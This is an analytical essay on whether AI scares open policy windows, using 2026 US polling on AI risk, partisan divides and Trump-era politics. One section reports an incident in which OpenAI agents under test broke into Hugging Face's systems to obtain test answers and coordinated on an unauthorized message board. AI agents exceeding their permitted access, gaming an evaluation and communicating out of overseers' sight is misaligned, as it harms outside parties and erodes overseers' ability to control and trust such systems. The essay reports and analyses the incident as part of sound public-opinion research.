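The idea of a policy window, which Herd does not use, comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon distinguished between the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. A window opens when a crisis or an election lets people bring all three together. They can then present a proposal they already have as a solution to the current problem, but if they start drafting only after the crisis, they are often too late.

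A scare can bring a problem to officials' attention, but it doesn't supply the legislation to address it. Elections can also create opportunities for policy change, and Herd has become interested in them. In August 2026 he published a post arguing that the 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes.

In 2023, one of Herd's readers offered nuclear weapons as a precedent, arguing that people had feared the bomb since 1945 but nobody restricted the arms race until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1961 scared commanders on both sides, who signed a first agreement in 1962. The crisis actually took place in October 1962, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. That treaty was not the first restriction either, because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

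The corrected history still supports the idea that a fright can make agreement easier. It also fits Kingdon's theory, because the three governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958 and had proposals to return to. But the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

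A frightened public could get even less if governments follow calmer experts, as Herd expects. But some experts shared the alarm in September 2026. Axios reported that alarm became bipartisan in Washington about a day after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and the company's head of alignment science put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%.

### Government control or a closer race

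Herd gave his clearest view of what public alarm might achieve in a 2024 post. At best, he thought, people would insist that the government take control of all AGI projects and use them responsibly, which he called "a least-bad scenario". He already considered a government takeover of AGI overwhelmingly likely if progress was gradual, so alarm might mainly affect its timing and terms.

Government control alone would not make the work safe. In one of Kendiukhov's scenarios, a ministry orders a laboratory to switch off its safety measures because they are hurting the country's industry.

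Herd feared a severe slowdown in the United States alone. China might then catch up, and both countries might cut corners on safety to stay ahead, or China might win outright. The danger depends partly on whether China is racing. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Herd wrote that most people who follow the question believed China had not been racing, and that its decision whether to do so would depend substantially on American attitudes and intentions. If so, what an alarmed American public demands matters as much as how alarmed it is, because calls to beat China could help start a race that calls for shared limits might help prevent.

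In a comment written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Herd called legislation to stop the company highly unlikely, because he thought the case against its approach was not strong enough to convince the public or legislators. He added that people would build agents illegally, or in countries without such laws. In late 2025, he expected widespread panic but still had little hope of a shutdown. He thought slower development and fewer groups with dangerous systems might still improve the odds of survival.

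### If 40% of people agreed

*Our current big stupid*, a short 2024 post by the LessWrong user robo, had raised the question of what to ask for. In it, robo expected a moment when 40% of people would realize that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population was losing its job every month. robo complained that almost everyone on LessWrong was analysing AI and almost nobody was working out how governments could stop dangerous systems if the public wanted them to.

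robo's example of a plan was to treat the manufacture of advanced AI chips like uranium enrichment. Researchers would study supply chains, find the points where a few factories or machines are essential, and work out which of them lie in countries the United States can't sanction alone. In the comments robo explained why chips make a better target than ideas. A ban on research fails if a few people ignore it, but scientists who know how to build a dangerous system still can't do so without the hardware.

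Some commenters replied that policy specialists were already discussing such things in private, where government employees can speak more freely. One commenter was working on preparations for AI emergencies, but thought that much of the field kept to ideas that were already politically acceptable. That somewhat supports robo's point, because a scare might suddenly make other ideas acceptable. Another commenter objected that any delay would be short and that somebody would build the technology eventually, so research on making it safe mattered more.

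Commenters also disagreed about whether 40% of the public could achieve anything. One cited a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who tried to predict which policies the American government adopts. In their statistical model, the preferences of average citizens had a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. But another commenter quoted the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, who noted that the whole model explained only 7% of the variation in outcomes. The weights could still be right, but most of what decides policy lies outside the model, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after a major AI scare.

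How the 40% are split between the parties could matter more than their number. If they came from both parties, many legislators would have worried voters to answer to, whichever party was in power. If nearly all of them belonged to one party, a bill might not pass until that party won an election, and the other party might campaign on repealing it.

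## American opinion after the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The episode is relevant to Herd's premises that scares lead the public to take the danger of AI more seriously and that views on AI risk do not yet follow party lines.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had built only for research. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but the evidence suggested that the agents were only trying to do well on the test.

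The public learned about the incident in stages. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

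The story grew when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they had learned from six days of work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the Washington Examiner picked out the figures most likely to alarm a general reader. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

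The incident was much closer to the kind of scare Herd had in mind than Bing Chat was, because the agents were capable and pursuing a goal. But the victim was a company that most Americans had probably never heard of, and nobody's daily life changed.

In early September the warnings started coming from people inside the industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had said AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. A few days later, on 8 September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly and called on other staff to rethink their work. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that human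 extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that senior employees tended to be the most worried.

### Questions asked more than once

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after an event. Very few pollsters did this in 2026, and those that did found no dramatic change.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53%. But this question is a poor measure of the incident's effect on opinion, because someone could read about 700 agents attacking a company, become much more worried about the future of humanity, and still expect AI to remain useful at work.

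In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2), so opinion may not have changed. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so any rise between the two polls is more likely to reflect later news, such as Coxon's resignation, than the first reports of the break-in.

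The polling company YouGov has asked a question much closer to Herd's subject, about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) surveyed more than 20,000 adults on 3 April 2023, three days before Herd published his essay and about two months after Bing Chat appeared, and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. If the scares of early 2023 raised concern, at least some of the effect seems to have worn off within two years, although the 2023 sample was much larger and YouGov may have drawn it differently.

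By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45% in 2023. This is the best evidence that many Americans have come to take existential risk more seriously, but it is weak evidence that the Hugging Face incident persuaded them, because a comparison across three years can't show when opinion changed. Overall concern had already risen by 6 points between March and June 2025, a year before the incident.

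The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) recorded opinion just before the incident. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both.

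Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, expected opinion to move quickly once the danger became real to people. He compared it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the issue would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change how much AI mattered to voters. Their view resembles Herd's, but Herd writes mostly about what people believe, while Jain and Yank-Jacobs were explaining why a belief many people already held had so little effect on their politics. The 6% is a more useful baseline than the 27% for that purpose.

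### High numbers in September

Several other polls from September produced alarming headlines. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In a poll for Politico, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

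These polls show widespread concern, but not whether it was new. The 63% and The Argument's 27% don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, because people can see a real possibility of something they don't think is likely. Quinnipiac found that 80% were concerned in March and 73% in September. This doesn't show that concern fell, because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival.

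Even similar questions are hard to compare when different pollsters ask them. In January, a Fox News poll found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reported 71% in May, and AP-NORC's figure after the incident was 64%. Differences in samples and wording are a more likely explanation for these gaps than a sharp rise in worry in the spring followed by a fall after the biggest AI scare so far. All three polls found that a majority held this view, including the two taken before the incident.

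In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose that month, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Autonomous agents were still the smaller fear two months after the Hugging Face incident, a vivid example of agents doing damage that nobody had asked for. This is a little discouraging for Herd, since people who mainly fear criminals and hostile governments may want to keep AI in trusted hands and see less need to ensure that it can be controlled at all.

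### Jobs, data centers and company warnings

American opinion of AI was getting worse well before July 2026. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The figure had been 40% in 2023, so the rise in 2026 only returned opinion to where it had been around the time of Herd's essay. Gallup asks this question once a year, so its figures can't isolate the effect of one summer.

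Much of the recent worry is about work. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of respondents said AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported similar fears from a survey in late June, before the incident.

Data centers are another source of hostility. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The second round of interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident can't explain the rise in opposition.

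Local anger about data centers can evidently grow without people becoming gloomier about AI itself. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a data center in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64% gave water use. But some of that anger may still affect answers to broader questions about AI. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up could reasonably tell Reuters and Ipsos that AI is having a negative effect on society without having heard of the Hugging Face incident.

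One person can also hold several of these fears at once. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator* and the robots that "came back and killed everybody". A poll that records only that he is worried about AI doesn't show which fear came first or what prompted it.

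The effect of the AI companies' warnings on opinion is even harder to separate from that of the incident, because the warnings came between the break-in and the September polls. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some respondents may have been reacting to those calls and to Coxon much more than to what the agents did.

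On the other hand, the incident may have made people more willing to listen to warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention when many similar warnings had not. HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026) mentions two earlier warnings from the same year. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying the world was in peril, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the danger of losing control. If people took Coxon more seriously because they had just read about runaway agents, his influence was partly an effect of the scare. Herd predicted something like this when he wrote that scares would give AI safety researchers a public hearing.

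There is a simpler explanation, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed with the person leaving. That would have been news even if the agents had never escaped. The polls don't show which explanation is correct, and both may be partly right.

### How far apart the parties are

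Herd's premise that opinion did not follow party lines was sound when he wrote it. In YouGov's 2023 figures, conservatives were 3 percentage points more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

By 2026, Democrats and Republicans clearly differed on some questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The table compares this result with other polls from before and after the incident.

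| Share who said that | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they were very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| AI was developing too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| government had done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026 | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| the risks of AI were very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% |
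| AI was developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | – | 54% |

The figures for strong concern in March and for very serious risks in September are almost the same in every column. The questions differ, but the similarity suggests that the partisan gap was already more than 20 points before the incident and did not widen much afterwards. The parties differ mainly in how strongly they are concerned, since 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI in March.

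The two rows about speed look more worrying. Democrats gave nearly the same answer in both polls, while the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September. Republicans may have begun to follow President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. The gap could also come from the pollsters' methods, since YouGov recruits volunteers for its panel, while AP-NORC selects its panel by random sampling. Only another poll by one of them could show which explanation is right.

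The answers about extinction give more reason for concern about polarization. Between 2023 and 2026 liberals went from slightly less worried than conservatives to 17 points more worried, entirely because liberals' views changed. The split over whether global warming had begun widened in much the same way, mostly because Democrats grew more convinced. Herd guessed in 2025 that worry about AI would spread faster than polarization. On YouGov's question, at least among liberals and conservatives, the rise in liberals' worry accounts for both the spread of worry and the growth of polarization.

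Some of that division existed before the incident, though the scare may have added to it. In an earlier YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race.

Opposition to data centers, by contrast, rose among both Democrats (from 57% to 69%) and Republicans (from 39% to 54%) between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews. The gap between the parties narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15, even as the issue attracted much more attention. This counts against the prediction that salience alone will make AI partisan.

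### Safety, Trump and China

How divided the parties look depends heavily on whether a question mentions a politician. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, included questions about both priorities and the president. The pollster isn't named in the one-page results, so they deserve somewhat less weight than the other polls, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is too large to be sampling error.

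When asked what they prioritize most on AI, 80% of Democrats chose safety and 10% chose innovation. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Safety led by 70 points among Democrats and 55 among Republicans.

The net scores of Democrats and Republicans were 104 points apart on Trump's handling of AI policy, about seven times the gap over safety. Among Democrats, 4% approved and 86% disapproved, for a net score of -82. Among Republicans, 40% approved and 18% disapproved, for a net score of +22.

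Most of this probably has little to do with AI. Trump's net score for his overall performance as president was -91 among Democrats and +53 among Republicans, a difference of 144 points. Democrats seem to have applied their general opinion of him to AI. Republicans did this much less, as 42% of them were unsure about his AI policy but none were unsure about his presidency. While 73% of Republicans put safety first, only 28% thought that Trump did. Many Republican voters had apparently not yet adopted a party position on AI, which leaves room for the persuasion Herd recommends, but also for Trump to persuade them first.

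Fortune reported that by early October the leaders of the main AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump had pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to reporters that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but the Democrats had gained little from this. Only 23% of adults trusted them more on the issue, compared with 21% for the Republicans, and 39% said that neither party could do a good job.

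The public seemed ready for regulation. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

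Competition with China could undo this agreement. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to maintain a lead over other countries, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose the lead. Respondents could choose safety without saying what they would give up for it. Politico's poll asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Americans were split, with Trump's voters especially likely to care about keeping the lead. A legislator who relied on the first result might expect strong support for a slowdown, then lose much of it when an opponent mentioned China.
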